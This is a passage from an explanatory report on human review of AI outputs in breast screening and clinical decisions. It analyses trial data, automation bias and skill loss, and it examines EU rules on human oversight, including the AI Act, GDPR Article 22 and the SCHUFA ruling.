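Most women's scans were therefore read by one radiologist instead of two, but a radiologist still looked at every scan and decided whether to recall the woman. Some other kinds of screening can work without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which an AI looked for eye disease and met its accuracy targets without a specialist checking its results at the time.

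Lång, Josefsson and colleagues gave two reasons in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* for leaving the final decision to a radiologist. Doing so kept false alarms down, and it was a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements while the status of AI that reads mammograms alone remained uncertain. The second reason would apply even if the radiologist did not improve accuracy.

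The researchers also wanted the AI to influence the radiologists. Designers of human review usually try to prevent automation bias, but Lång and colleagues set out "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk and to look harder when they knew it was high-risk.

Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out of the trial. This is weak evidence that patients accept AI, because women took part unless they refused, and a human still read every scan.

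### Cancers found and missed

The table combines the results from Hernström and colleagues with those from the final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

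| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

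The workload fell by 44%. This would save radiologists about 970 hours if they read 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which show what screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if it led to at most 20% more of them. It led to 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it passed. But the trial did not establish that AI-supported screening misses fewer cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the count, but the difference could be due to chance.

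The higher sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. About two-thirds of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. But some of the extra cancers would have turned up at a later screening, and others might never have harmed the woman. The trial measured neither deaths nor unnecessary treatment. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and the AI group had no more low-grade early growths, the kind most likely to be harmless. Lång told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer.

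The result does not apply directly to the United States, where mammograms usually have only one reader, as a radiologist pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Removing the second of two readers is a much smaller change than removing the only one.

### When review reduces errors

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI read alone, so it doesn't directly show what the remaining radiologist adds.

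Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but she also spoils a share *w* of the AI's right answers by replacing them with wrong ones. Their error rate together is:

combined error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

A reviewer who lowers one AI's error rate can raise a more accurate AI's error rate, even if she is equally careful with both. For example, a reviewer might correct 40% of an AI's errors and change 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 40 errors and adds 27, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.7%. If a better AI is wrong in only 50 cases, she corrects 20 errors and adds 28 or 29, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%.

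Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate, e, is greater than w/(w + c), where w is the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer makes wrong and c is the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. For this reviewer, that threshold is about 7%. To improve on an AI that errs in 1% of cases while correcting the same share of its errors, she would have to make fewer than about one in 250 right answers wrong. A reviewer who signs everything unread, as some insurers' doctors reportedly did, leaves the AI's error rate unchanged.

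Both c and w will change as AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to see, which would lower c. A doctor who trusts the AI more will override it less often, which would lower both. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and treats all errors as equally bad, which matters a great deal in cancer screening.

### What the Swedish radiologists added

Lång and colleagues' first report breaks down the results for 39,996 women in the AI group by score. This allows a rough comparison with the software working alone and recalling every woman above a fixed score.

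| Who decides on recall | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists with AI (what happened) | 861 | 244 |
| AI alone, recalling every score of 10 | 2,875 | At least 208 |
| AI alone, recalling the riskiest 1% | 490 | At least 136 |

The last two counts are minimums, because some scans that the radiologists dismissed may have shown cancers that surfaced later, known as interval cancers. In earlier studies of the same software, 45% of interval cancers were in scans that scored 10. At the trial's final rate of interval cancers, that would add about 28 cancers to the 208. The total of about 236 would still be slightly fewer than the radiologists and the AI found together, with more than three times as many recalls.

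The radiologists' oversight was meaningful because they clearly improved on this AI, mainly by dismissing false alarms. In the full trial, they were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. But the software is now more than five years old, and radiologists would presumably add less to a newer version.

The radiologists' contribution is harder to judge on the scans that scored 1 to 9. On these, single readers found 36 cancers and recalled 404 women who turned out to be healthy. If we treat the AI's score as an all-clear, the radiologists corrected 36 errors and made 404 new ones. Few women would conclude from these counts that the review did more harm than good, because a false alarm usually means worry and more tests, while a missed cancer can be fatal. The radiologists also had information that the AI lacked. About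 a quarter of the recalls in this group were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

The case for a human reader is weakest for scans that the AI scores from 1 to 7. Radiologists read 30,464 of these scans and found six cancers. At 50 scans an hour, that is about one cancer for every 100 hours of reading.

AI alone can find more cancers than a single human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography system, used 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, and the first human reader detected 43.7%. The AI also raised slightly more false alarms, about 57 per 1,000 healthy women compared with the reader's 48.

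### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides some of the clearest measurements of c and w. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the formula to the results.

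| Radiologists | Right when the AI was wrong (c) | Wrong when the AI was right (w) | AI error rate above which review helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

Even the most experienced radiologists would have improved on the AI only if it was wrong more than a quarter of the time. These figures are probably much too pessimistic for real screening, because no patient's health was at stake and choosing a neighbouring grade counted as an error just as missing a cancer would. The Swedish radiologists, who had to make a yes-or-no decision about real women, did far better.

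Reviewers can also overlook what the AI misses. In an eye-tracking study in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A Swedish radiologist reading a scan with a score of 2 could easily make the same mistake. Interval cancers did not rise in the trial, so any such effect was probably small or outweighed by the AI's benefits. The British study was too small to establish how common the problem is.

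### Doctors who saw evidence against the AI

A radiologist who doubts the AI can look at the scan again, but some errors show up only in what later happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice those errors.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

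The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On average, each physician left about 13 patients in the second group untreated, and the drug would have cured six or seven more of them. Asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, physicians gave average scores of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer was 50 for both.

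The physicians were nearly right about the patients for whom the AI had led them to expect little, but wrong about those it had labelled "highly sensitive". One likely reason is that they followed the label and left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. They therefore had little chance to see how many would have recovered anyway, which was the evidence against the label.

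In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero.

These results don't show that doctors trust AI more than other advice. Vinas's study had no comparison group that worked without labels or with labels from a human expert, and an earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public when the labels weren't presented as AI. In another experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human. The physicians in Vinas's study knew nothing about the disease and had no reason at first to doubt the labels. A doctor who knows the patient and the drug would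 probably do better. But the physicians' attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on how much the labels influenced them, so a doctor who is sceptical of AI isn't necessarily better at catching its errors.

### Rejecting correct output

Most of this research tests whether doctors follow bad advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often they reject good advice. Three physicians ranked the answers of three AI models to 315 difficult cases that included images. The main model, OpenAI's o3, could search the literature and use other tools, and it showed the physicians its steps. It was right in 34.9% of these cases. The physicians ranked it first in 23.9% of the cases it got wrong, and did not rank it first in 4.6% of the cases it got right.

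If we take these results at face value, c is at most 76% and w is about 5%, so review would help as long as the AI's error rate stayed above roughly 6%. But the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so ranking an answer first doesn't prove that they would have acted on it. And rejecting a wrong answer corrects the error only if the doctor then finds the right one.

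The ranking also distorts the comparison with the same model without tools. Physicians failed to rank the version without tools first in 52.9% of the cases it got right, which Yan and colleagues count as aversion to AI. In many of those cases, the version with tools may also have been right and had a better explanation.

### Doctors and AI as teams

A broader test of doctors' review compares the doctor, the AI and the two together. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of such comparisons across 106 experiments, not all of them medical. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, posted as HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, likewise found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but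 the team rarely gets the full benefit of both clinician and AI.

In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed up to three diagnoses for complicated kidney cases. Their lists included the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases when they worked alone and 57.5% when they had an AI's suggestions. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, scored 77.1% by itself.

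The clinicians rarely dropped a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion, so automation bias can't explain this gap. They more often failed to adopt a right suggestion. If they saw the same answers that GPT-5 gave alone, they must have ended up wrong in at least a quarter of the cases that it got right. That is a very high rate, although they may often have stuck with their own first idea rather than changed the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues, whose results the same paper cites, found a smaller gap. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it, while the AI alone scored 90%.

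Pooling the studies doesn't yet settle the matter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten published studies that met their criteria by June 2025. Clinicians with a language model scored about five percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and management than clinicians without one, but this average came from two studies. A new study's result would probably fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. AI improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% still contained factual errors, so involving a human did not guarantee that anyone had checked the facts.

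### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer's ability may also decline once AI does part of the work. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* appraises. They measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, in examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced an AI that points out such growths, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

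A fall of six percentage points is large for such experienced doctors, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. It also can't show whether the decline lasted or would occur among doctors in other specialties.

Patients benefit while the AI is in use. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable or wrong, because the hospital then relies on the doctor. If skill loss lowered the earlier reviewer's c from 40% to 30%, the AI's error rate would have to be above 9%, rather than 7%, for review to help.

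Experience with AI might also make reviewers better. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers in the first report and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it, though the difference could be chance. Lång and colleagues had warned that proof of safety could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time.

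### Rare errors and better review

An average error rate can hide the most harmful errors. A doctor might easily notice a dose ten times too high, while the correct answers she wrongly changes might involve a choice between two similar drugs. The reviewer who raised the error rate from 5% to 5.85% would still do more good than harm if the errors she corrected were, on average, about one and a half times as harmful as those she added. This is a strong objection to judging reviewers by a simple count of errors, but it assumes that they are good at catching severe ones, which the studies of wrong advice did not measure separately.

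A doctor who sees one case at a time also cannot detect some serious failures, which show up only when someone monitors results across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. When researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, its scores had shifted enough from the earlier data that they needed to reset the threshold for an alarm.

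Hospitals can change c and w by changing the order of reading. The analysis of 52 clinical studies found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgment first. Mock jurors, however, were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's answer. The order that protects a doctor in court may therefore be worse for patients. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan that the AI rated above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' independence, but they still have to do all the initial readings.

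Training is an obvious remedy, but there is little evidence for it so far. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Viñas told DHInsights, in *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), that training in critical thinking reduces the mistaken belief that a useless treatment works.

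Choosing which cases to review may help more. Suppose the AI that errs in 5% of cases can identify a doubtful fifth, where it is wrong 17% of the time, and is wrong in only 2% of the rest. If the same reviewer checks only the doubtful cases, the overall error rate is about 4.1%, compared with 5% for the AI alone and 5.85% if she checks everything. As with exam marking, the AI's confidence would have to be reliable, and no doctor would look at four in five cases. Many of those patients might still ask for her review, even though it would roughly double their error rate, from 2% to 4.1%.

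## The European Union's rule on human oversight

Sweden's breast-screening trial kept a radiologist on every scan partly because this was a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements. The European Union has since made human oversight a general requirement for high-risk AI systems through its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 sets duties for the provider, the company that supplies a system, and Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As of December 2026, neither set of duties applies yet, because legislators postponed both in July.

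### What an overseer must be able to do

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that a provider must enable overseers to do. The examples in the table involve a hypothetical radiologist who checks an AI that looks for brain bleeds.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the radiologist |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | She knows that it raises false alarms when patients move, and notices if alarms suddenly double |
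| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that an all-clear from the AI may make her search less carefully |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of a bleed or only a high rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can report no bleed although the AI flagged one |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She can switch it off, and the scans go back into the ordinary queue |

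These are all abilities, and the provider has to supply them only "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers could have all five and still never catch an error. The article also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A court might read that requirement more strictly, but the article gives no measure of effectiveness.

Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each result. It does require this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. No similar rule covers cancer diagnoses or exam grades. Under Article 14 alone, a hospital could have one specialist monitor an AI's performance while its results took effect without individual review.

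The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A radiologist with only two minutes for each scan could still be competent, trained and authorised to override the AI. Her best legal argument for more time would be that time is part of the necessary support. The Commission plans further guidelines on these duties, which could settle the point.

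A deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fine falls on the organisation rather than the overseer, so in this respect the Act works against the moral crumple zone.

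### Which systems count, and from when

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One applies when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before it is sold. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Medical Devices Regulation among these product laws. Most AI that reads scans or suggests diagnoses would qualify this way.

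The other route is a list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. The entries closest to education, health and care cover AI that people use to:

- decide admissions, assess what pupils have learned, choose their level of education or detect cheating in tests
- decide, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare
- assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance
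- prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients

An AI that marked school exams or helped a council set an elderly man's hours of home care would therefore normally be high-risk. A robot that washed him would not be on the list, although it might qualify as a regulated product. AI that private insurers use to decide when to stop paying for care, the subject of the nH Predict lawsuit, may also be missing from the list, because the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims.

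The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. The European Commission gives the example of software that assigns pupils to schools using facts such as where their siblings are enrolled. This counts as profiling, so the software isn't exempt.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delaying both dates took effect on July 27. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26.

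An AI system already in use before a cut-off date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old, unchanged system indefinitely without meeting either article.

These duties might stop applying to medical AI before they take effect. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the July amendment left medical devices under both the AI Act and device law. But the Commission has separately proposed a reform of device law. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, though they could still apply to manufacturers indirectly through later rules under device law. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the campaign group Health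 Action International objected that an earlier attempt at the same change would leave devices with the "high-risk" label but no meaningful obligations.

The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026. That day, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, so it has an interest in the outcome. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final law.

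Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make a decision about them. Pupils will therefore have to be told when an AI marks their exams, but this rule does not cover patients when the AI that analyses their scans is high-risk only as a medical device.

### When a human decision counts as automated

An older rule already applies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

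The obvious way to avoid the rule is to have a person sign off on automated decisions. Regulators anticipated this, as Green (2021) shows in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires oversight that is more than "a token gesture", and the UK's regulator warned that rubber-stamping a decision does not exempt it from Article 22.

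In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the company gave only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court handling the case said that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

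The Court wanted to close a gap in accountability. The lender couldn't explain the score behind its formal decision, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing. In February 2025 the Court held that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data.

The SCHUFA ruling matters for any reviewer who nearly always agrees with an AI. Suppose a company scores how much home care elderly people need, and a council officer signs off the results. If the officer follows almost every score, the company may be making automated decisions under Article 22, regardless of how the council's paperwork describes the process. The company would then need to fit one of the article's exceptions and provide the related safeguards.

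The Court did not specify how often an organisation must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Frequent agreement doesn't by itself show that reviewers are deferring to an AI, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate AI will also agree nearly every time. An organisation that overrode its AI more often to prove its independence could do harm. Suppose an exam board's AI gives the wrong grade in 1% of cases and the board expects its reviewers to change 5% of grades. Among 1,000 grades, 10 are wrong. Even reviewers who corrected all 10 would have to change 40 correct grades to reach the target, so the error rate would rise from 1% to 4%.

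In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful", without defining the word. He found two flaws in these policies.

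The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges overrode algorithms more freely, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output, and explaining the algorithm's recommendations sometimes led people to trust wrong ones more. Green thinks the problem is partly inherent in the task, because organisations adopt an algorithm when it predicts better than their staff do and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

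Green's second criticism is that oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to the people who use them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who bought and sold the system were more responsible than those who used it.

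He proposes "institutional oversight" in place of a blanket rule that a human must be involved. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide mostly on its own, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion, humans should decide, and they should use a trustworthy algorithm to help only where rigorous research shows a benefit. Under this scheme, an algorithm might be better suited to detecting a tumour than to deciding how much risk a frail patient should take to have it removed.

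If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would first have to prove that they could do the job. It would run experiments with ordinary people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the reviewers after the system went into use. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

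### What can be said for the rule

Green was writing about the Commission's original proposal and other early policies, and the final AI Act meets some of his concerns. Human oversight is only one of its safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the others, including risk management, data governance and accuracy. Article 26 also puts duties on the organisation, so it cannot simply blame a reviewer it never trained.

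The Act's treatment of automation bias is less convincing. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better AI is harder to supervise because people trust accurate systems more and notice fewer of their failures. The current Article 14 does require overseers to remain aware of automation bias, contrary to the essay's complaint that it ignores such problems. But if the bias survives training, as Green reports, awareness alone probably won't remove it.

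A better defence is that oversight sometimes works. Green acknowledged that Allegheny County's screeners had overridden many of their tool's errors. The Swedish trial, whose final results appeared in 2026, comes close to the proof Green asks for, because it compared radiologists using AI with ordinary practice before wider adoption. Other recent experiments support Green. Physicians in Vinas's 2026 study followed meaningless AI labels even when other results contradicted them, and kidney specialists with AI suggestions did worse than the AI alone. None of these studies compared overseers who had everything Articles 14 and 26 require with overseers who didn't, so they can't show whether the rule itself improves decisions.

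Green's standard of proof could also leave people suffering from human errors that nobody has measured. A large screening programme can run a trial with 100,000 women, but a small council probably can't test its care assessors in the same way, and it might have to keep its current method until it can. It would be fairer to test the existing practice as well and adopt whichever arrangement does better.

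A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy might still be able to explain a decision and reopen it. This is a reason to give somebody those powers, but that person need not review every case beforehand, and she may learn too little from a short review to explain the decision later. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a commentator who complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". If that attitude is common, Green is right to worry that a reviewer's presence discourages people from asking whether the system works.

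### Conditions that an inspector could check

Requirements that use words such as "effectively", "authority" and "support" are easier to enforce when those words refer to something an inspector can measure. The table lists seven suggested conditions for meaningful oversight, some of which go beyond what the two AI Act articles and Article 22 require.

| Condition | Closest EU wording | What an inspector could check |
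| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent information | Ability to interpret the output correctly | Whether reviewers use evidence that the AI did not select or summarise |
| Enough time per case | "Necessary support" | Minutes spent on each case, and daily quotas |
| Authority to override without penalty | "Authority", and the ability to override | Performance targets, pay and disciplinary records |
| Known error rates | Ability to understand the system's limits | Local error rates, including for different groups of people |
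| Test cases with known answers | None | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and of correct outputs that they spoil |
| Published override rates and their accuracy | None | Later outcomes for a sample of overridden and accepted cases |
| A route of appeal | Right to contest some automated decisions | How many people appeal, how long they wait and how many succeed |

Giving reviewers independent information has the best support. Allegheny's screeners had their own evidence about each family and were less likely to follow wrong scores, but the study didn't vary what they knew, so it can't show that the evidence was the reason. It is unclear whether reviewers should also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this helped, but the analysis of 52 clinical studies found the opposite.

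Some reviews, like Cigna's reported batch denials, are plainly too short. In less extreme cases, the right review time is largely guesswork, because neither the Swedish trial nor the Allegheny study compared longer reviews with shorter ones. A minimum time would be easy to enforce, but its effect on errors is untested.

The effect of removing penalties for overrides is also untested. The contrast between Allegheny County and naviHealth is suggestive, but the two workplaces differed in too many other ways for it to settle the question. Even if an employer promises not to punish overrides, a jury might still hold a doctor liable for dismissing a correct warning.

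Nobody can tell whether human review helps without knowing the AI's error rate, because a reviewer who improves a poor AI can make a very accurate one worse. The rate has to be measured where the AI is used, since systems can behave differently at a new site, as Google's mammography system did in Britain. This arithmetic doesn't show that reviewers decide better once they know the rate. Green cites research in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes, so more information doesn't always help an overseer.

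A hospital could directly measure what share of an AI's errors a reviewer catches by planting test cases among her ordinary ones. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, she has to read about 5,000 to see 50 real errors. Planting 50 errors would give the hospital an estimate much sooner, with a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points. The hospital would have to make the planted cases look like the AI's real mistakes and withdraw them before anyone acted on them. Allegheny's software fault was an accidental version of this test. It showed how reviewers behaved, but not whether regular testing would make them better.

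Override rates are easy to publish but misleading on their own, as the exam board's 5% target shows. They become useful when someone later finds out whether the human or the AI was right. The Swedish researchers could do this because they followed women for two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed. Utah's reviewers could report only whether they agreed with the AI, which doesn't establish whether a renewal was safe. Green also recommends checking whether overrides favour one racial group over another. No one has tested whether publishing any of these figures improves decisions.

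Most appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals succeeded in 2023, which shows that appeals can correct errors, but few patients appealed. Green points out that a right to human review after a decision relies on people who have already been harmed to request it, and many of them lack the knowledge or money to do so. An organisation could reduce this problem by having its appeal reviewers also check a random sample of unchallenged decisions. If they reversed many of these, the organisation would know that people who never complained were also getting wrong decisions.
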